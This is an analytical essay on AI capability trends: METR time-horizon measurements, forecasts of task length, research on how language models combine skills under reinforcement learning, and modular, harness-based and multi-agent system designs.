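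The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested models on a real project, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then had six models try to improve on a recent record, giving each up to $10,000 per run.

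METR calculated the break-even budget, below which the agent is cheaper than a person for the same improvement. It ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The comparison is also unfair to the agents if the remaining improvements are harder to find than the earlier ones were. Still, current agents would have to do far better before they could take over the project.

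The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary work at AI companies. For two ranges of task length, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The last two rows below are rough calculations from those estimates. They use the same kind of curve as METR and place each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
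| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but it started far lower. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Both 80% values could be badly wrong, because each curve is fitted to only two points, with none left to check the fit, and the values are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than OpenAI's. But they agree with Naam, who reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

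Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut work because their designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. His evidence about current reliability is strong, since benchmark extrapolations gave an 80% horizon more than 30 times too long. His evidence about the trend is weaker, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they assign as the models improved. People who trust an agent more will probably give it harder work. If so, the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

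An 80% average is also hard to reach across a mixture of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of one kind of coding task. If a quarter of all tasks stayed at that level, the agents would have to succeed at 98% of the rest to average 80%. So the 80% horizon for a whole job may stay short for years while agents take over large parts of it.

### Reasons to expect the trend to continue or slow

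The best reason to extend the trend is that the horizon has kept growing through several changes in how companies build models. Later measurements lie above the original line. The kinds of failure have changed as well. In the transcripts of failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues read, an early version of GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. An agent that notices its mistakes does not have the same risk of failing the task in every minute.

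That could make growth faster than exponential. Ord found that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people fixed earlier errors, but it could also be an effect of averaging people of different ability. A system that could recover from any mistake might have no limit on the length of task it could complete, and Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

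AI may also be speeding up its own development. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how METR tried to explain Anthropic's faster progress (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). METR ruled out more computing power as the cause. It thought a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that neither would explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust.

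The trend could also slow, because spending and computing power can't multiply forever. Suppose half of the horizon's doublings since 2024 came from rising spending, and spending then stopped growing. The doubling time would go from 3.6 months to 7.2, and a horizon of one working year would be more than three years away instead of 20 months. Some of the recent growth may also have been a one-off gain, because companies began with very little reinforcement learning and could expand it quickly. They can't keep that pace once it takes up much of their computing power. And if reinforcement learning mainly improves work that a program can check, the horizon could keep rising while AI's ability at most office work fell further behind.

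### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month trend and predicted that AI would reach a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. Extending that trend from o3's 110 minutes gives a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is four times as long. Kwa and colleagues also predicted that a one-month horizon would probably arrive by the end of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, and this now looks like the more accurate prediction.

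*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, instead overestimated reliability. According to a commenter on tdo's post, its curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would reach that level in time, and was right by METR's measurements, which put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on a popular coding benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%.

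Specialists have also underestimated progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi recalls that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress this year to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR estimated that it was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi adds that outsiders could reasonably have missed the acceleration, because the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The faster growth became clear only with the scores of unreleased models.

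These are only a few forecasts, but they suggest forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do some of the time on tasks a program can check, and to overestimate what it can do dependably. The boldest current forecasts require both kinds of ability to improve quickly. Naam says influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. Even if the 50% horizon keeps doubling at the latest rate from Astra's one working week, it will not reach one working year until about May 2028, so those forecasts depend on growth accelerating further.

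## Combining skills inside one model

Work that takes a person a week usually needs many skills together. A model may have learned to read German, calculate tax and write a tactful letter without ever seeing a text that required all three. If it could combine skills only in ways it had seen in training, its separate skills would be much less useful than they seem.

Training can't include every combination, because there are too many. A list of 1,000 skills contains

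(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

sets of four, and about 8 trillion sets of five. For comparison, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimate that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has at most about 50 billion sentences. Few sentences demonstrate four skills, and those that do often demonstrate the same common ones. So a model that can handle most sets of four must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

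### A theory of how combinations emerge

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model should learn combinations almost as fast as it learns single skills. They make three assumptions:

1. Understanding a passage takes a random set of skills. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". A reader must work out whom "they" refers to, interpret "because", and know that demonstrations can turn violent.
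2. Multiple-choice questions can reveal whether a model has understood a passage. Its errors on them closely track its avoidable error in predicting the next word, which is the error left after subtracting the natural unpredictability of language.
3. The avoidable error roughly halves when developers make both the model and its training text ten times larger, as earlier experiments suggest.

Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. If we join the passages in pairs, it makes a mistake in at most 20% of the pairs. A model ten times larger, with ten times the training text, misunderstands 5% of passages and so makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair needs twice as many random skills as a single passage, and we can group those skills in twos. The larger model therefore handles pairs of skills at least as well as the smaller one handled single skills. Another tenfold increase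 extends the result to sets of four.

This is a lower bound, so real models could do better. But the bound assumes that skills occur together at random, and passages about sewing, for example, seldom contain formal logic. The proof also counts two skills as a pair when one belongs to the first passage and the other to the second. A model could therefore meet the proof's criterion by using the skills one after the other, without combining them.

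### The Skill-Mix test

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, then built Skill-Mix, a test of how well a model combines skills. It has 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each question pairs *k* random skills with one random topic, and the model must illustrate all the skills in a text on that topic of at most *k* − 1 sentences. When the team took the test themselves with four skills, they needed over seven minutes per question.

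| Full marks (best of three attempts) | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 marked the answers, including its own, and the team noticed that it slightly favoured models from its own family. In a stricter version, which left out common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, GPT-4's score fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six.

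To find out whether GPT-4 could have copied these combinations, the team estimated how many times each one would appear in the training text:

(frequency of a skill)ᵏ × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences).

If each skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and each topic in at most 0.22%, the result for six skills is about 0.001, so nearly all of GPT-4's successes with six skills must have been new combinations. For five skills the result is 0.07, which means more than a third of the successes were still new. For four skills it is about 4.7, so the calculation can't rule out that the training text contained them all. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which the team checked only for pairs, and it uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's secret training data. But the result for six skills leaves a wide margin for error, so it is good evidence that a 2023 model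 could sometimes combine language skills in new ways.

### Early evidence of failure

Other tests of the same period gave worse results. A model might correctly state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that the Vistula flows through Warsaw, yet give the wrong answer when asked which river flows through Curie's birthplace, a question that takes two steps, or "hops". Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. According to later research described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the linking fact (Warsaw) early in its computation, but the later stages don't use it.

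*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied longer chains of steps in three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the problem sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

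The models' written steps suggested that they were matching remembered patterns. On multiplication problems of one size that was not in the training examples, 82% of the correct final answers followed steps that contained at least one mistake.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that long chains must fail. As in Ord's half-life model, a model that makes an independent error with probability ε at each of *n* steps gets them all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 steps if ε is 1%. A second version of the argument gives the model a probability *c* of returning to the right track after a mistake. Its success rate on very long chains then has a ceiling of

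*c* / (*c* + ε).

Dziri and colleagues assumed *c* was tiny because they expected a model to recover from an error only by luck. The conclusion changes if a model can catch its own mistakes. With ε at 1% and *c* at 9%, the ceiling on accuracy is 90% even for very long chains.

### How later models did

The compositionality gap persists in some tests. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the two-hop question in up to 18% of cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It then gave them three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and one question. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of irrelevant text came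 first. These models are small by current standards, but the result counts against the idea that a model that learns individual skills almost automatically learns to combine them.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains by giving four reasoning models from early 2025 generated mathematics problems. The models' accuracy was nearly perfect on the simplest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. In one counting task, 32 attempts at the hardest level produced no correct answer, although an efficient method needs to track only 36 intermediate results.

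Accumulating errors explain only part of this. As matrix problems got harder, DeepSeek-R1 devoted less of its working to calculation, down from about 65% to below 40%, and more to guessing. The calculations it did were more accurate than on easy problems. Self-correction could also do harm. In about 38% of its wrong answers on the simplest problems, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one.

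Reinforcement learning helped with logic-grid puzzles, one of the tasks GPT-3 had failed at. Sun and colleagues trained a small model that could solve 30% of a set of these puzzles, and its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on puzzles of the practised difficulty and by 53 on harder ones. The same method helped much less with finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It raised accuracy only from 6% to 10% at the next level of difficulty and made no difference two levels above that.

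The point where frontier models break down has almost certainly moved since then. METR found that GPT-6 Astra completes some week-long software tasks, which would be hard to explain if the model could not recover from most of its errors.

### Whether reinforcement learning only selects

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so pass@64 reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

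*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that original models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems overall, including nearly every problem that the trained versions could solve. Smaller experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single training run in which success on the first attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

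Two papers provide evidence on the other side. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better in two attempts than the original model did in 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve within 32 attempts if the model had not already studied worked solutions to the same questions. If it had, the training only made its answers more consistent. But the gains in both papers could still come from making very rare successes common, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will usually fail 16 or even 32 times in a row.

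Even pure selection, which only makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, can make long tasks feasible. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If training raises its success rate per step to 99%, that chance rises to 37%.

### Teaching a model to combine

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model can combine skills. Each skill was a function that transforms a string of letters, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet. A model first learned what each function does through ordinary next-word training, and then had to work out g(f(*x*)), the result of applying f and then g.

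Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model could handle pairs it had not seen in training and chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-word training on the same data produced none of these gains. Reinforcement learning on pairs had apparently taught the model a general skill it was missing, how to use the result of one step in the next.

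*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the functions and rewarded the model only for the final string. It too found that reinforcement learning helped with combination patterns that appeared nowhere in training, while supervised training on worked examples often stayed limited to patterns the model had seen.

Other experiments varied what the model practised. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems over a finite set of numbers, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of string functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs that simulate moving objects.

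| Experiment | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Select and Improve* | Reinforcement learning on chains of 3 to 5 problems | Chains of 3 to 5 problems | Large gain if the model had first studied two-problem examples, none otherwise |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Reinforcement learning on chains of four functions | New chains of four | Under 3%, or about 50% if the model had first studied combined examples |
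| *Composition-RL* | Single problems or linked pairs | Chains of three problems | 40% after single problems, 69% after pairs (smallest model) |
| Sun and colleagues | Two mathematical skills, separately | Problems that need both | Little or no gain for most pairs, 15 points for the best |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Six kinds of simulation, separately | Simulations that mix them | Clear gain from near zero |

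The disagreement comes partly from how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Reinforcement learning rewards successes, so a model that never completes a chain has nothing to learn from. A few worked examples of combining skills fix this by making some attempts succeed. That would explain the first two rows. It may also explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded without such examples, since a model is more likely to complete a chain of two functions by luck than a longer one. *Select and Improve* reports a tension with their result but does not settle the cause.

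The kind of combination matters too. In the string experiments, the model can finish one step before starting the next. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded such problems. In one of their tests, a model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which requires seeing how the first idea applies to the objects of the second. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that its model did better because programs combine by joining modules, whereas the mathematics required new reasoning steps. Both studies used small models and only a few thousand training problems, so larger models might do better.

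The shape of a problem can also affect its difficulty when its length stays the same. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models learned to use more numbers than they had practised with, and arrangements they had not seen. But they still had trouble with expressions that nest most of the work on the right, such as 3 × (8 − (10 ÷ 5)), possibly because a model writing from left to right must commit to the outer steps before working out the inner ones.

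*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training a model on combined tasks also improves its separate skills, but training on the skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks. The practical lesson for developers is to train on whole tasks. This is easier in software than in management or diplomacy, where results are harder to check.

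### Acquiring a missing skill

Combining skills can't make up for a missing one. A model that knows contract law and French may be able to draft a French contract, but if it has never learned Basque, it can't draft one in Basque by combining its other skills.

Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models problems that looked familiar but needed a new method. In one, the model had practised counting arrangements of letters by going through the cases one by one, but the test problem required overcounting and then subtracting the invalid arrangements. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on such problems was often 0%. In one setting, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%, apparently by reinforcing the familiar method. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports the same pattern with simulated motion. Its model stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, even though it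 could combine the kinds it knew.

A model can acquire a missing skill more easily from a teacher model that already has it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that training on a stronger model's answers widens the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Researchers can also try to add skills one at a time. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains a few new vocabulary entries to stand for a skill, such as a rule for changing digits, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The training uses 100,000 examples per skill, some of which combine the new skill with old ones.

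This evidence suggests that current training methods are better at getting a model to recombine skills it has than at giving it a missing one. But it comes mostly from models far smaller than the frontier ones and from short training runs. The review also describes researchers who believe that reinforcement learning can discover new solutions given enough time and unfamiliar enough problems. The mathematical results of 2026 might be such discoveries, or very long recombinations of known methods. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what was in the training data.

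The difference matters most for work that changes from month to month. A user can explain a new skill to a model or give it a tool that supplies the skill, but a model without long-term memory soon loses the explanation, and someone has to retrain it to make the skill last.

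## Joining separate systems into one

When a model lacks a skill, its developers can connect it to another system that has the skill, without changing the model. Early chatbots often made illegal chess moves, although chess programs had been beating the best human players for decades. A programmer could fix this by passing each position to a chess engine and relaying the engine's move. The combined system could both discuss the causes of the First World War and beat the world champion at chess, while neither part could do both alone.

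A system like this is modular because it consists of separately built parts and something that assigns work to them. If the method worked as well for every skill as it does for chess, a developer could assemble a general agent from existing specialists instead of training a single model that can do everything.

### Proposals for assembling general ability

The idea of joining separate systems into one is older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the human mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. On this view, intelligence comes from how the processes work together.

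In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) similarly expects developers to produce a growing range of AI services, each of which performs a task such as translation or engineering design. He calls the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services. Agents are one kind of product in this picture, but progress doesn't depend on them. The most important service is the one that develops new services, because a fixed collection of tools could only do what its builders had anticipated. If users needed a skill that no existing service had, the system could create one that did. However, this moves much of the difficulty into the development service, which would have to be extremely capable.

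Drexler's services are developed deliberately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general ability could also emerge without anyone planning it. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In the paper's example, one agent is asked for a financial report. It has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

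Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect such networks. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better way of assigning work to existing agents. People might also fill gaps in the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and people did only narrow jobs for them.

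This is a hypothesis about the future, and the financial report shows only how a few agents might complete one kind of task. A network that could do most intellectual work would need to find the right specialist for almost any request, including kinds it had never handled before.

### Whether the parts will fit together

Peter Voss, founder of the AI company Aigo.ai, argues in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* (Towards Data Science) that narrow systems are highly unlikely to lead directly to AGI. One reason he gives is that their designs and data formats differ too much for developers to combine them, let alone make them support one another. Another is that most of them lack faculties such as lasting memory and the ability to learn from a single example, which he says "can't just be 'bolted on'". For example, joining a translation program to a chess engine produces a system that still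 has no lasting memory.

The writer David Chapman has made the related complaint that drawing a diagram of an AI system, with arrows between suggestively named boxes, does not solve the hard problems of building a general agent. An arrow from "planner" to "chess engine" works only if something can recognise when chess is relevant, describe the position correctly and decide what to do with the answer. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, joined a language model to a separate planning program. It played well against people, but its developers had to do a lot of engineering to connect the parts for a single game.

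Language models now do much of this connecting work. A model can read the description of an unfamiliar tool, judge whether it suits the task, write a request in the right format and interpret the reply. The tool's internal design hardly matters, because the two parts only need to exchange text. This is a good answer to Voss's point about incompatible designs, but a weaker one to his point about missing faculties, because a tool can supply a fact or a calculation more easily than an ability to learn.

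If a language model connects the parts, most of the system's generality comes from a part that was already fairly general. The chatbot with a chess engine is a broad system with one added skill, so it gives sceptics little reason to believe that narrow parts alone could add up to a general agent.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

Between 2008 and 2013, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could rapidly improve itself until it surpassed everyone else. They disagreed partly about whether powerful AI would need many tools or a few general methods. Hanson expected AI to resemble most technologies, which improve through thousands of small insights spread over many projects. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten important insights separated the AI programs of that time from superhuman AI. He also doubted that anyone could automate a job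 like biology research without building a mind that could learn many other jobs.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising approach? | Yes | No | Language models far surpassed it without using it |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on better methods? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Methods | Both mattered, but progress took vastly more computing power than Yudkowsky expected |
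| Will AI systems be able to share what they learn? | Yes, as designs become standard | Only with difficulty | Designs converged and developers reuse trained models, but combining the knowledge of two unrelated language models is still hard |
| Will one simple design learn many fields? | Doubtful | More likely, though he made no clear prediction | Yes, after training on an enormous amount of human writing |

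People who have revisited the debate judge it differently. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, and Hanson about computing power. On sharing, some readers think Hanson was right because nearly everyone now builds on the same basic design, while others side with Yudkowsky because companies usually train new models from scratch. Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3 as evidence for his side, since it learned many fields without a separate design for each. But GPT-3 also relied on a huge amount of human knowledge, which Hanson had considered essential.

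Today's commercial systems combine one general model, which does most of the reasoning, with many specialised tools that the model calls.

### An assembled system at work

Suppose a bakery chain uses a system in which a language model coordinates a sales database, an accounting program and a tool for running calculations. The chain asks which of its twelve shops lost money last month.

1. The manager splits the question into smaller tasks. It needs each shop's sales, each shop's costs and the difference between them.
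2. It chooses the sales database for the first task and writes a query that specifies the shops and dates.
3. The harness runs the query and saves the twelve sales figures in a file, so that the manager does not have to keep them all in the text it reads.
4. The manager checks the result. If there are only eleven figures, it looks for the missing shop and tries again.
5. It goes on to the costs, then to the subtraction, and finally writes the answer.

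The system can fail in three ways at each step. The manager may make a routing error, such as choosing a database that records orders instead of payments. A specialist may make a mistake in its own work, although a database seldom does. An error may also arise when information passes between them. For example, if the sales figures include tax and the cost figures do not, the answer will be wrong even though both tools worked correctly.

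Notes also create a hand-off, because the system at step 20 depends on what it saved at step 2. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes how agents that compress their notes can lose instructions that have not come up for a while. For example, an agent might lose an instruction to leave out a shop that is closed for repairs, even though it needs that instruction at the end of the task.

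### How errors add up

If the manager routes 95% of steps correctly, the specialist does 99% of its work correctly and 98% of hand-offs are clean, the chance that a step succeeds is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922, or 92%.

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.922²⁰, or about 20%.

Now add a checker that catches 90% of failed steps and allows one retry. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught and then succeed at the second. The chance of one or the other is

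0.922 + (0.078 × 0.9 × 0.922) ≈ 0.9866,

and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to about 76%.

| System (all figures invented) | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 92.2% | 20% |
| Perfect specialists | 93.1% | 24% |
| Perfect routing | 97.0% | 55% |
| Checker and one retry | 98.7% | 76% |
| Checker, but only half of retries succeed | 95.7% | 41% |

Making the specialists perfect barely improves the system, because they were already its most reliable part. This is a numerical example of Chapman's complaint. A developer could connect superhuman tools and still have a system that usually fails, if the manager often chose the wrong tool.

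The last row matters because a retry is often not independent of the first attempt. If the manager chose the wrong database because it misinterpreted the question, it may well choose the same one again. A checker based on the same model may also make the same error and approve the result.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements per step can make much longer tasks possible. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a system can complete with overall success rate *s* is

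*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The original system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 8 steps. Adding a checker raises the success rate per step by only 6 or 7 percentage points, but the system can then complete a task of about 52 steps with the same 50% chance.

Like Ord's half-life model, these calculations assume a constant, independent chance of failure, which the evidence has not confirmed. *The Horizon Gap* proposes instead that a run tends either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in 2,518 runs often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Assuming that the checker would catch 90% of failures could therefore be far too optimistic.

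### A million steps without an error

Error correction can work extremely well when the steps are simple. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models at the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

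Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which saw only the information needed for that move. The system asked for the move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. It also threw out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the correct move with probability

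1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per move, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. The real system made every move correctly, using relatively small models that did not reason at length before answering.

This is an impressive demonstration that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. But Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and they describe automatically finding a good way to divide a task as an open problem. Every move also had a correct answer that the models were more likely to give than any particular wrong one. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In the bakery example, the hard part is working out which steps the question requires, and voting on each step would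 not help if the manager had left one out.

### What a harness can add

Connecting software can greatly improve a model's performance even when it adds no specialists. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in a second, which only preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long conversations. When ARC Prize turned off Astra's extra reasoning, the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best score in the first. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

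OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly in the first harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger effect.

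These results weaken Voss's claim that developers cannot add missing faculties, since a change outside the model fixed a serious memory problem. However, OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The harness restored that access, which is easier than giving a model a faculty it was never designed for.

A change of harness can easily be mistaken for progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so the improvement was still large, but it was 55 points instead of 92.

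ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how patrols would move, then a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is a small version of Drexler's service that creates new services. It suggests that a general model may build many of the specialists it needs, at least for games with fixed rules where it can quickly see whether a program works.

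### Teams of agents compared with one

Developers can also build a system from several agents that each run a language model. These teams often outperform a single agent, but they usually use more computing power, so a comparison is fair only if the single agent has similar resources.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and the system pasted their results together. In the second, an orchestrator assigned the work, in the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions and a matched limit on total steps.

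| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but individual results varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages without saving any work.

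The agents that worked separately did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37% compared with 47% for a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is approximate because their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results, and the software and command-line results rest on 20 tasks per configuration.

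Communication has a cost that better organisation cannot remove entirely. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, express it with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* a message written from *C*. If I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount of information that *C* gives about *Y*, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

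A summary of a file can't contain more information about the answer than the file does, so an ideal reader would always prefer the file. Real models overlook things in long texts, so a good summary may help them. Teams of agents are therefore most likely to outperform a single agent when there is too much for one agent to read.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that take several steps, giving single agents and teams the same budget for reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best kind of team 38%. With 100 tokens, debating teams scored 37% and single agents 29%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent either came first or was statistically indistinguishable from the best system.

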